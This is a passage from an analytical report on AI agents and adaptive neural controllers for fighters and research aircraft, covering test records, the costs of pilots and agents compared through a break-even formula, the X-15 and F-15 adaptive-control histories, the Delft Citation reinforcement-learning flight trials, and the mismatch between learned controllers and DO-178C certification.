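The test conditions were favourable, however, because the teams chose the tasks, the airspace and the starting positions, and could put off a difficult test until the agent had passed easier ones. Search describes how ACE teams tested each agent in software simulation and then with the aircraft's hardware before it flew. Such a careful programme ought to produce few accidents, so its record is a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in ordinary service, where it could meet bad weather, damaged sensors and unexpected traffic without preparation.

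A safety pilot's interventions can also keep failures out of the record. If the pilot disconnects an agent that is about to make a fatal mistake, the flight ends safely and counts as a success unless the team reports the intervention. A complete public account would list every disconnection, by pilot or by monitor, and the hours flown by each version of the agent. The statement that nobody used the safety switch during the 2023 dogfights is useful, but it covers only a small part of the flying.

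DARPA studied whether pilots trusted the agents. Test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, while an agent handled the dogfight and the pilot managed a larger battle. Researchers could use the recordings to judge whether a pilot relaxed enough to leave the agent alone, but not whether the pilot was right to do so, since people can trust an unreliable system after a run of good flights.

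Officials have been fairly open about this uncertainty. Valpiani told reporters in 2024 that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. In July 2026, more than three years after agents began flying the X-62A, he was managing the AIR programme and announced the first VENOM flights. He said then that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

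## What it costs and how long it takes to train a pilot and an agent

The flights on the X-62A and the Gripen E showed that agents trained mostly in simulation can control a fighter, but not that an agent costs less than a pilot. The two costs are hard to compare from published figures. The US Air Force knows roughly what it spends on a new pilot, but companies that build agents seldom publish prices along with their computing speeds and simulated flying hours.

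### The price of a new pilot

The most widely quoted US figures come from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the Air Force. Mattock, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *The Relative Cost-Effectiveness of Retaining Versus Accessing Air Force Pilots*, compared the cost of training new pilots with the cost of paying experienced ones to stay. Sandboxx's *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* lists their estimates for each type of aircraft, with the equivalents in 2023 dollars.

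| Aircraft | Cost per pilot, 2018 dollars | Cost per pilot, 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 transport | $1.1 million | $1.3 million |
| F-16 fighter | $5.6 million | $6.8 million |
| F-35A fighter | $10.2 million | $12.3 million |
| F-22 fighter | $10.9 million | $13.2 million |

Each figure is for a "basic qualified" pilot, who has finished formal training but has no experience in an operational squadron. It covers every stage from the first flight screening, including the student's pay and housing, the flying hours and the upkeep of the training fleet. Training an F-22 pilot costs about ten times as much as training a C-17 pilot, largely because the F-22 costs far more per hour to fly.

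RAND's estimate of $5.6 million to train an F-16 pilot includes fixed as well as variable costs, according to Statista's *Estimated total cost of training a basic qualified pilot by platform*. The Air Force would still have to pay the fixed costs if it trained one fewer pilot, so it would save less than $5.6 million. RAND's figure is a good estimate of the average cost of training a pilot, but it overstates what the Air Force would save by replacing a few pilots with agents.

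The Air Force has used similar figures. Its manpower chief told Congress that preparing a pilot for a fifth-generation fighter, such as the F-22 or F-35, cost about $11 million, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The High Cost of the Pilot Shortage* reports. She also described a shortage of 1,211 fighter pilots at the end of fiscal 2016 as a $12 billion capital loss, which works out at $9.9 million for each missing pilot. At RAND's cost for training an F-16 pilot, the loss would be $6.8 billion.

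Giving a pilot experience adds a good deal to the cost of training. In the late 1980s GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that training an F-16 pilot and giving that pilot experience cost $5.3 million in total. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is nearly $12 million in the 2018 dollars RAND used, about twice RAND's figure for training alone. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may have counted costs differently.

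A civil flight school in the US typically charges around $100,000 to take a beginner to a commercial licence, about one-fiftieth of the cost of training a basic F-16 pilot. Most graduates then work as instructors to build up the hours that airlines require, so they don't pay for those hours themselves.

### Years of experience and a lasting shortage

An Air Force official says in The War Zone's *The Truth About The Air Force's Biggest Changes To Pilot Training* that the basic pilot course takes 52 weeks. Fighter pilots then learn their particular aircraft, so they typically need about two years to reach a squadron.

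Becoming experienced takes much longer. The Air Force has said that a fighter pilot needs nine or ten flights, or sorties, a month to be ready for combat (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum*). Assuming each sortie lasts an hour and a half, nine a month add up to 162 hours a year. At that rate, a pilot would need about 12 years to match the 2,000 F-16 hours of Banger, the pilot who lost the AlphaDogfight Trials. In fiscal 2023, the last year for which the Air Force released figures, pilots flew about five and a half sorties a month. At that pace, reaching 2,000 hours would take about 20 years.

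John Venable, an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, said in September 2026 that pilots who were not deployed flew only one sortie a month. He based this on conversations with commanders and pilots, so it is much weaker evidence than an official count. But the Air Force agrees that its pilots fly too little. It requested 1.147 million flying hours for fiscal 2027 but said it needed 1.3 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Requests 1.1M Flying Hours in 2027*.

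The Air Force has been short of about 2,000 pilots for more than twenty years, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower Then Fix the Air Force Pilot Crisis* (2025). In 2024, it had nearly 1,850 vacancies, 1,142 of them for fighter pilots. By April 2026 the shortage had grown to 2,470, according to the vice chief of staff's testimony to Congress (Lamontagne, 2026, *Current Readiness of the Joint Force*). By September it was 2,407 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year*).

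Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting readiness* (2025) reported that the Air Force expected to graduate 1,500 new pilots that year, a target it had long struggled to reach. The Air Force now sends students to civilian flight schools for basic flying. Officials expect this to shorten the course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Undergraduate Pilot Training Program Targets 1,500 Pilots Annually* (2025). If it also lowers the cost of training a pilot, any cost advantage of training an agent instead will shrink.

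Training more graduates will not quickly fill the posts that need experienced pilots. That shortage could last 20 years, according to Ryan (2026) in *Air Force: Pilot Shortage Could Last 20 Years*. The Mitchell Institute, which argues for a larger Air Force, mainly blames the shrinking fleet, because a squadron with few aircraft cannot give many newcomers enough flying. It also argues that simulators cannot replace live flying for developing a pilot's judgement. If this is right, an agent would ease the shortage only by taking over work that experienced pilots now do. An agent that flies only one kind of manoeuvre well would leave most vacancies open.

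### Saab's academy and a billion simulated flights

Agents gain flying hours much faster than pilots. Saab trains its air combat agents in what it calls the AI Fighter Pilot Academy, which uses Sferical AI, a computing centre in Linköping, Sweden, that Saab owns jointly with Ericsson, AstraZeneca and others. The centre has 1,152 of Nvidia's GB300 graphics processors. AIN reports that Saab can use them to run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its earlier computers, which were built around ordinary processors, took to run it 1,200 times.

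If the period is one hour, as the wording suggests, each graphics processor must simulate flight about 870,000 times faster than real time. At ten commands per simulated second, that is 8.7 million steps per second on each processor. A simple flight model might run that fast, but detailed simulations of radar and weapons would probably be much slower, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

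Even the older computers could simulate 1,200 hours of flight per hour, so the 500,000 hours that Helsing reports for its Centaur agent would take them 17 days. The new machines would take less than two seconds. Saab had already used the older computers to train agents that it considered ready to deploy, and it wanted the extra speed to improve and field new versions more quickly.

The calculation also exaggerates how much faster an agent learns. The training algorithm has to update the policy between rounds of practice, and a billion flights with the same policy improve it far less than a billion spread over many successive versions. Faster training also doesn't correct faults in the simulator. The small interceptor drone's policy was trained in a simulator with a mistake in its code for turning, which more processors would not have fixed.

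Large numbers of simulated flights are more useful for testing a finished policy. By the calculation used earlier for crash-free drone flights, a billion simulated flights without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a billion, with 95 per cent confidence. No flight-test programme could fly anywhere near a billion flights. But the result would hold only for the simulated aircraft in the simulated conditions.

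Computing is probably a small part of an agent's cost. Saab has not published what the centre costs to use, but if each processor rented for $5 an hour, running all 1,152 continuously for 30 days would cost about $4.1 million, less than training one F-16 pilot. Smaller projects need very little computing. The search for settings for the Turkish aerobatic agents took a week, and training the Norwegian drone took 16 minutes.

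### What the flight programmes cost and how long they took

DARPA announced the ACE programme in May 2019. Its agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, three years and seven months later, and first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, after four years and four months. A student who began pilot training in May 2019 could have been flying in a fighter squadron well before the F-16 flight. By September 2023, the agents had shown that they could manoeuvre against one opponent at close range in one modified jet. Saab's agents had been flying for around two years when the company called them ready.

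The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because ACE had to develop the method as well as use it. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme aimed to increase trust in combat autonomy. It spent part of its time measuring how much pilots relied on the agents. Later agents can use the software, test procedures and safety limits that ACE developed. By 2023 its engineers were retraining agents daily, so a second agent for the same aircraft should take much less than four years, though how much less depends on the assurance it needs.

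DARPA requested a modest sum for ACE early on, at most $9.3 million for fiscal 2020. *Network-Centric Warfare Technology* (2019), the agency's budget request for that year, places ACE in a $99.5 million project with several other programmes, and the six listed before ACE account for $90.2 million of it.

The flying stage cost more. Lockheed Martin won a contract in September 2022 to prepare full-scale aircraft for the agents, initially for $11.7 million and now for as much as $27.8 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001122C0141*. The contract's latest possible end date has moved from February 2025 to August 2027. Host's *US DARPA awards Calspan contract for Air Combat Evolution* reports that Calspan received $14.1 million over four years to modify up to four L-39 jets. Dynetics had a 16-month, $2.6 million contract to develop battle-management software, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA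 selects Dynetics for ACE programme*.

These three contracts are worth up to about $44 million, nearly all of it for test aircraft. The sum excludes the developers' work on the agents, the software framework from Johns Hopkins, and the Test Pilot School's crews and fuel, so it is a minimum for the cost of ACE. Because ACE did not aim to certify anything, the sum is of very little use in estimating the cost of assurance.

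Less is public about AIR, the successor programme. BAE Systems won $4 million for the first phase, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems wins $4 million in DARPA cash for AI programme*. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* shows that the budget line that includes AIR received $252 million in fiscal 2025, but that line also paid for experimental aircraft, missiles and a giant seaplane. Converting standard F-16s under VENOM is a further expense.

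### How many pilots an agent would have to replace

An agent costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so whether it saves money depends on how many pilots it replaces. Let *F* be the fixed cost of development, flight tests and assurance, *h* the cost of training one pilot and *c* the cost of installing one copy of the agent. Training *N* pilots costs *hN*, while *N* copies of the agent cost *F* + *cN*. The two are equal when:

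N = F / (h − c)

*F* is unknown because nobody has yet taken a learned controller for a fighter through full approval. If *F* is $500 million and *c* is close to zero, then with RAND's $5.6 million for *h*, the agent breaks even at 500/5.6, or about 89 pilots. For comparison with the assumed $500 million, a 2025 report to Congress estimated that developing a US version of the newest export F-16 would take four to five years and $925 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026).

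An agent in service would also need updates, and the authorities would have to approve each one. Five updates at an assumed $50 million each would raise the fixed cost to $750 million and the break-even point to about 134 pilots. The break-even point also varies greatly with the kind of pilot.

| Pilot replaced | h | Break-even, no updates | Break-even, five updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-17 | $1.1 million | 455 | 682 |
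| F-16 | $5.6 million | 89 | 134 |
| F-22 | $10.9 million | 46 | 69 |

If training a civil pilot costs $100,000, the break-even point would be 5,000 pilots, assuming no updates to the agent. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for fighters than for airliners, even before considering the stricter safety standards that passengers expect.

The F-16 result also depends on the other assumptions. At a fixed cost of $925 million, the agent would have to replace 165 pilots to break even. If each copy needed $1 million of computers and sensors, the original break-even number would rise from 89 pilots to 109. All of these numbers are small compared with the Air Force's 1,142 vacant fighter posts in 2024, so an agent that could do a fighter pilot's whole job would pay for itself fairly easily.

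The money could also go towards pilots. The Department of the Air Force's fiscal 2027 request includes $0.5 billion for "adversary air", which provides opponents for pilots to train against. The department says this will raise pilot production by more than 90 a year. An agent with the same fixed cost would have to replace about that many pilots, although the adversary air spending also makes training more realistic, and the new pilots would still need other training.

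### Where the comparison breaks down

The agents have not yet replaced any pilots. Test aircraft carry a safety pilot, so the air force pays for both the pilot and the agent. The AIR programme will also start on crewed F-16s before its agents move to an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to DARPA's *AIR*. As long as a fully trained pilot has to be on board, the agent saves nothing on training and cannot break even.

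A partial saving is possible. If the agent makes a fraction *s* of a pilot's training unnecessary, the formula becomes:

N = F / (sh − c)

If an agent handled close-range manoeuvring well enough for pilots to skip a tenth of their training, it would save $0.56 million per pilot and break even at about 893 pilots instead of 89. A tenth may be optimistic, because pilots would still need to learn dogfighting in case they had to take over from the agent.

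The formula also treats a pilot and an agent as equivalent, although the pilot can do far more. The $5.6 million pays to train a pilot who can take off, navigate in cloud, deal with an engine failure, recognise an unclear order and judge when to abandon the mission. Experienced pilots also teach new ones. The Turkish engineers had to train a separate model for each manoeuvre, and each public test of fighter agents covered a narrow task. If a fighter pilot's job consisted of ten such tasks, and each cost an assumed $100 million to develop and assure, *F* would be $1 billion and the break-even point would be about 179 pilots. But some of the job, such as noticing that the plan no longer makes sense, cannot easily be divided into tasks that engineers can score.

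The comparison also leaves out pilot turnover, and including it would favour the agent. Many US pilots can leave after about ten years, when their initial service commitment ends, and the air force has to train replacements. If pilots left at that point, keeping 50 posts filled for 20 years would take roughly 100 pilots. An agent that stayed in use for 20 years could then break even with only about 45 posts, or 67 with the five updates.

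RAND's training figure excludes the flying that pilots must keep doing to stay proficient. The Air Force's 2027 request includes $9.9 billion for 1.1 million flying hours, an average of $9,000 an hour across all its aircraft. At 162 hours a year, a fighter pilot's flying would cost about $1.5 million annually and exceed the original cost of training within four years. Ten years of flying would cost $14.6 million. Adding the $5.6 million for training gives $20.2 million and reduces the break-even point to about 25 pilots.

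That number is rough, partly because it uses the average cost of a flight hour across the fleet rather than the cost for an F-16. Uncrewed aircraft would also need some flying to check the equipment and train the people who work with them. But a frozen policy works just as well after a year on a disk, whereas pilots' skills decline within weeks without practice. This is a better argument for agents than fast training, because the saving recurs every year.

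Unlike pilots, who make different mistakes, all copies of an agent have the same faults, so an opponent who discovers one can use it against the whole fleet. If the air force has to withdraw the agent because of a fault, no copy can fly until engineers have corrected it and the authorities have approved the correction. An air force that relied on agents might therefore have to keep trained pilots in reserve, which would reduce the saving.

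### Who argues that agents are cheaper

Supporters rarely compare an agent's full cost with a pilot's. DARPA (2019) argued when it launched ACE that AI could handle split-second manoeuvring while pilots directed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft. It said this would keep pilots "safer and more effective", an argument about what each pilot can achieve. Saab emphasises how quickly it can train and improve agents, and says its own computing centre avoids the high cost of renting computing time elsewhere. Cilan and colleagues mention that experienced pilots' simulator time is expensive, but they want their agents to help train more pilots.

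The detailed figures for pilots come from people who want the Air Force to retain its pilots. RAND concluded that larger bonuses would maintain the pilot force more cheaply than training more pilots, and the manpower chief used the $11 million figure while explaining why pilots leave. These are sound reasons to publish the cost of a pilot, but neither the study nor the testimony covered whether software could do the job for less.

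The cost argument is most direct in plans for uncrewed aircraft, where removing the pilot can also make the aircraft cheaper. The Congressional Research Service says the Air Force wants "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters, to be affordable enough to buy in large numbers. Some analysts think cheap drones and AI should make the US military less concerned with how many crewed aircraft it has. The Air Force says the new aircraft will add to its crewed fighters, not replace them. It plans to increase its crewed fighter fleet from 1,098 in fiscal 2026 to 1,558 by 2035, which would require more pilots.

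## Neural and adaptive controllers on piloted research aircraft

The agents on the F-16 and Gripen E sent commands to a conventional flight control law, which moved the control surfaces. A few research programmes have put a learned or adaptive component in the flight control law itself, on crewed aircraft. Their main aim was a controller that could cope with damage and faults. Some of these controllers also change during flight, and engineers have argued about the risk of this since an accident in 1967.

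### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Within minutes it climbed from air dense enough for its control surfaces to work, reached a near vacuum, and came back down, so its flight controller needed very different gains at different times. Engineers first tested self-adjusting flight control on it in the 1960s, according to *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024).

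The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a control system built by Honeywell. A high gain makes an aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected a slight oscillation, then lowered them a little. It could therefore keep them near the highest usable value without measuring speed or height. It adjusted only a few gains, so it learned far less than a neural network does.

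On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. The joint NASA and Air Force accident board found that an electrical disturbance had degraded the control system during the climb. Adams was distracted, misread an instrument and may have had vertigo, and the aircraft drifted off its heading until it was travelling sideways. It entered a spin at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound. At about 118,000 feet it came out of the spin, upside down and diving, but still high enough to recover.

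The MH-96 then began to oscillate in pitch, which prevented it from lowering the gain. The strength of a control loop depends on the gain multiplied by the effect of the control surface, which grows as the air thickens. If that effect quadruples while the gain stays the same, the loop becomes four times as strong, but engineers commonly design for a gain margin of only about two. The pitching grew until the loads exceeded 15 g, and the aircraft broke up above 60,000 feet, killing Adams.

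The adaptive system did not cause the spin, and Adams might not have recovered even with fixed gains. Engineers still cite the accident because the MH-96 had worked on the aircraft's 64 earlier flights and then failed in untested conditions, which are where supporters of adaptive control want to use it.

### NASA's neural-network F-15

From 1999 to 2009 NASA and Boeing tested neural networks on a modified F-15B, in a programme that Emami and colleagues summarise. The control law was built around an equation for the aircraft's motion:

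dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here *x* is the aircraft's state, such as its pitch rate, and *u* is the control command. The function *f* describes how the aircraft would move with the controls neutral, and *g* describes the effect of the controls. To get a desired rate of change *r*, the controller solves for the command:

u = (r − f) / g

Engineers call this dynamic inversion, and it works only as well as the estimates of *f* and *g*. Suppose one degree of elevator produces a pitch acceleration of 2 degrees per second squared in the controller's model. To get 6 degrees per second squared, the controller moves the elevator by 3 degrees. If damage has halved the elevator's effect, the resulting acceleration is only 3 degrees per second squared.

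The programme's first generation used neural networks to estimate the numbers in *f* and *g*. Engineers trained these networks on the ground for the 1999 flights. By 2003 they had added networks that could revise the estimates in flight, but the control law did not make full use of the revisions. The flights therefore tested whether a network could learn about the aircraft, but provided little evidence about whether a network could fly an aircraft safely.

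The second generation flew from 2006 to 2008. A neural network added a correction to the command from dynamic inversion and changed its weights during flight to reduce the remaining error. Pilots flew with the network on and off while software simulated faults on the healthy aircraft, for example by holding one tail surface still.

After simulated structural damage, the network clearly improved control in pitch. With faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. An adapting network probably adds to this risk, because the pilot and the network react to the same error and each may correct for the other.

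The engineers responded by restraining the learning. They changed the network's inputs because some were too closely correlated and the gain was too high. They also made the weights shrink gradually and added dead zones in which small errors caused no learning. The results reported in 2009 were much better, but NASA had retired the aircraft that January.

NASA then began the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project to find adaptive laws that engineers could understand more easily and verify thoroughly. The F-15 had shown that a complicated adaptive design could behave unpredictably when an unexpected fault occurred. A law with a few adjustable numbers is easier to analyse than a network with many weights, because engineers can work out what happens at the extremes of each number.

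Emami and colleagues also warn that fast learning in designs of this kind amounts to a high gain, which can drive the actuators to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out. The X-15 broke up because its controller's gain stayed too high. Some neural control laws come with a proof that their errors stay bounded, but the proofs depend on assumptions that damage could violate, such as that the controller can measure every relevant state.

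### A frozen policy for a simulated business jet

Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet, as a research aircraft. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a controller on a detailed simulation based on flight data from this aircraft. One agent turned the error in height into a target pitch angle. Another moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder to reach that angle and the commanded bank angle, while a conventional controller handled the throttle.

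Each agent trained on the fault-free aircraft for a million steps, or about 2.8 hours of simulated flight. The researchers then froze both policies and introduced six faults that had not occurred in training.

| Fault | Response of the frozen policies |
|---|---|
| Rudder stuck at 15° | Stable, with steady errors of 15° in roll and 5° in pitch |
| Ailerons 70% less effective | Almost unchanged |
| Elevator limited to 2.5° each way | Little affected, but maximum pitch rate halved |
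| Part of the tailplane lost | Stable, with large errors in pitch and height |
| Ice on the wings | Climb completed, with a 20 m height error and 13% less speed |
| 300 kg of cargo moved to the back | Stable, but slow to descend |

With the weakened ailerons, the controller more than doubled its aileron movements without any learning. The roll error lasted longer than usual, and the same fixed function responds to a lasting error with a larger command.

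Dally and van Kampen conclude that conventional model-based controllers cannot achieve such robustness. This conclusion is too strong, because they did not test one on the same six faults. They compared their results mainly with published tests of other learning controllers, which were run under somewhat different conditions.

The researchers also retrained the inner agent on each damaged aircraft. In five of the six cases, the retrained agent did no better than the frozen one, or did worse. The clear exception was the stuck rudder, where retraining removed most of the error in roll and pitch. This is only weak evidence against adaptation, because the retraining was a complete new run on the ground and the method was unreliable even on a healthy aircraft. Only 26 per cent of 27 training runs produced a controller that met the accuracy target. Engineers can discard the failures before flight,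 as the researchers point out, but a controller that passes a test on a healthy aircraft may still behave badly on a damaged one.

In the Delft thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) says that simulation studies of this kind left out important dynamics of real sensors and actuators. Neumark modelled these effects and gave the policy a memory of earlier measurements, which made it less sensitive to noise and delay. This work was also done in simulation, to prepare for flight tests of similar frozen policies.

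### Learning from nothing in flight

A different kind of reinforcement learning has flown on the Citation. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, describe a controller that began each trial with no prior knowledge of the aircraft and learned to control it within about a minute. They call it the first flight of such a system on an aircraft in the class covered by CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes. The Citation and its experimental fly-by-wire system meet that standard, but the learning controller is not certified.

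The team, from Delft and the German Aerospace Center, chose a method with few adjustable numbers and no neural network, partly so that people could interpret what it learned. A thousand times a second, the controller fits a simple model of how the aircraft's motion is changing:

Δx(next) ≈ FΔx + GΔδ

Here Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and Δδ is the change in the position of a control surface. *F* describes how the motion carries on, and *G* describes the effect of the surface. The controller also estimates the total cost still to come, which plays the part of a critic. For a single control surface, the cost at each step is:

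c = Q × (tracking error)² + R × δ²

*Q* and *R* set how much accuracy matters relative to avoiding large control movements. The controller then uses reinforcement learning with a cost in place of a reward, choosing the Δδ that minimises the estimated total cost.

The team limited the risk in several ways. The controller worked on either pitch or roll, never both, while the other control surfaces stayed fixed. It tracked computer-generated rotation rates rather than a pilot's commands. Engineers could disconnect the controller using one laptop and see live data on another. A "watchdog" display compared the motion predicted by the controller's model with the measured motion, so that people could step in if the model went wrong.

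At first the controller learned in stages. It moved the control surfaces for about 20 seconds to fit its model, froze the model, trained for up to 40 seconds, and froze the result before the test began. Later the team let all the learning continue throughout the trial. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists all 36 trials.

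| Campaign | Learning | Trials | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | In stages | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | In stages | 2 | 1 |
| August 2023 | Continuous | 11 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Mainly continuous | 15 | 2 |

The criterion for success was lenient, since some of the 29 successful trials had an oscillating response. The published examples last roughly one to two minutes, so all 36 trials together probably amount to about an hour of learned control.

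Two of the early failures happened because the controller had estimated *G* with the wrong sign and frozen it. Moving the elevator down should lower the nose, so *G* should be negative, but the estimate was positive. Suppose that one degree of elevator changes the pitch rate by −0.5 degrees per second, and the pitch rate needs to rise by 1 degree per second. The correct command is −2 degrees. A controller using an estimate of +0.5 commands +2 degrees instead, so the pitch rate falls by 1 and the error doubles. Its next command is twice as large and still in the wrong direction. On the Citation, this took the aircraft out of normal flight conditions.

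The Citation slowly rolls away from level flight if nothing corrects it, and in two trials it had done so by the end of one learning stage. Continuous learning worked better, even though the estimates of *G* remained erratic. The team had also improved its test procedure by then, so the change in learning method may not explain the whole improvement.

### How close the flights came to real damage

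The team used flaps and landing gear as a substitute for damage, because extending them changes how the aircraft responds. In August the pilots set them before the controller started learning. In December they also moved them while it was learning, which is much closer to a sudden fault. The controller passed when the pilots lowered and raised the landing gear, and in all three trials where they extended the flaps to 15 degrees and retracted them. It failed both trials where they extended the flaps further, to 40 degrees, before retracting them.

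The evidence supports the controller's adaptability only for modest changes, although Konatala and colleagues consider it validated. The controller failed every time the largest change occurred while it was learning. Extended flaps are also a milder change than damage, because the manufacturer designed the aircraft to fly with them.

The team set 15 requirements and checked 11 of them. It did not test the controller against turbulence, engine failure or pilots' standards for good handling, or measure basic qualities such as overshoot. Before the flights, the team used a search program to find the combination of errors in the aircraft model that would most disrupt the controller, then adjusted the controller to handle it. But the search varied the effect of the control surfaces by only 10 per cent, whereas Dally and van Kampen simulated losses of 70 per cent. The team had also planned to connect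 the flight computer to a simulated aircraft before flying, but the simulation was not available in a suitable form.

Konatala and colleagues suggest that the controller could become a "potential lifeline in flight emergencies". It may, but no trial included an emergency.

### The dispute over controllers that change in flight

The argument for adaptation is that designers cannot foresee every kind of damage. Neumark points out that engineers could tune gains in advance for particular faults, but that there are too many possible faults to cover them all. A controller that measures the effect of its own commands could in principle fly a damaged aircraft without anyone diagnosing the damage, provided the aircraft can still fly. Dally and van Kampen report that loss of control in flight accounted for 61 per cent of deaths in commercial aviation accidents between 2009 and 2018, so the potential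 benefit is large. But that category includes pilot error and bad weather, and a better controller could have prevented only some of those deaths.

The argument against adaptive controllers is that they keep changing after they pass their tests. Earlier tests of a frozen policy still count as evidence about it, but an adaptive controller's response depends partly on the turbulence, sensor noise and commands it has encountered since it was switched on. Testing 1,000 flight conditions, each with 1,000 plausible histories, would take a million tests instead of a thousand. Konatala and colleagues report that the FAA has never certified an adaptive flight control system, although the works they cite for this date from 2005 and earlier.

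The Citation trials complicate this argument, because five of the seven failures happened with staged learning, in which the controller froze its parameters in flight and then took control before anyone had tested the result. Freezing a policy makes it safer only if engineers then test the frozen version and reject it if it performs badly.

Adaptive controllers that learn quickly are also more easily misled by noise. The Citation's controller fitted its pitch model by multiplying the weight of old measurements by 0.99593 at every step. At a thousand steps a second, a measurement one second old has 0.99593¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent, of the weight of a new one. This short memory lets the controller detect a fault almost at once, but a brief run of bad readings can look like a fault. A longer memory would give steadier estimates, but the controller would fly a damaged aircraft with an out-of-date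 model for longer.

The controller also has to keep moving the controls to learn. Konatala and colleagues added a small, regular oscillation to its commands, because steady flight provides little data on how an aircraft responds to its controls. This is harmless on a healthy jet at 3,000 metres, but extra movements could make matters worse on a damaged one. A controller that started from nothing would need 20 seconds of these movements before it could help, during which an aircraft falling at 50 metres per second would lose 1,000 metres. A controller that was already learning when the fault occurred would avoid most of this delay, but it would have to run throughout every normal flight and could go wrong on any of them.

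Most recent designs compromise between adaptability and safety. *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) describes a system that combines dynamic inversion and an adapting network, much like the F-15's, and adds a fixed-gain controller to help keep the aircraft stable. Engineers can also limit how far the adapting part may move the controls, or have a conventional monitor disconnect it. Such limits reduce the harm from bad learning, but they also restrict how far the controller can depart from its designers' assumptions, which it may need to do after severe damage.

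## Why existing certification rules do not fit a learned controller

Freezing a controller before flight stops it from changing after its tests, but a frozen neural network still fits poorly into the process authorities use to approve flight software. For airliners and other large civil aircraft, that process begins with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it.

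### How the severity of a failure sets the standard

The US rule on these assessments, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended, covers flight controls as well as engines. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the approximate maximum acceptable rate for each grade of failure. The last column of the table shows the matching level in DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software.

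| Severity | Worst effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

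A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of that type. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate among them, which allows each failure about once per billion hours.

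A learned program that replaced an airliner's flight control law could cause a catastrophe with a few wrong commands, so it would need level A. Military authorities approve their own aircraft, so the X-62A and the Gripen E did not have to pass this civil assessment.

Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. This calculation does not work for three copies of one program, because they all contain the same mistakes. The FAA also acknowledges that a complex system has too many possible states for engineers to test them all. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of how carefully the developers specified, wrote and checked the program, and for more of it at the higher levels.

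### One requirement, from sentence to code

At level A, every requirement must link to more detailed requirements, and those must link to lines of source code, as Hardware AI Review's *Can You Certify AI and Machine Learning Components Under DO-178C?* explains. Reviewers follow the links in both directions, so they can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

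Suppose an aircraft must stay below an angle of attack of 25 degrees to avoid a stall. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air.) For a conventional control law, engineers might derive a more detailed requirement: above 20 degrees, reduce the nose-up command whenever the pilot is pulling back on the stick. A programmer then writes a line such as:

if angle > 20 and stick > 0, reduce the nose-up command

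A reviewer can trace the requirement to this line. Level A also requires a strict form of code coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself, and three tests are enough to show that here.

| Angle of attack | Stick | Does the law reduce the command? |
|---|---|---|
| 22° | Back | Yes |
| 18° | Back | No |
| 22° | Neutral | No |

The tests show that the line does what its author intended. Engineers use calculations, simulation and flight tests to find out whether starting at 20 degrees leaves enough room to stop before 25.

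For a neural network, engineers can write the same requirement and turn it into a penalty in the reward. Training then adjusts many thousands of weights, none of which represents the 25-degree limit. The source code on the aircraft only multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. With different weights, the same code could run a network that ignored the limit. Reviewers can therefore trace the requirement only as far as the file of weights, which they cannot interpret.

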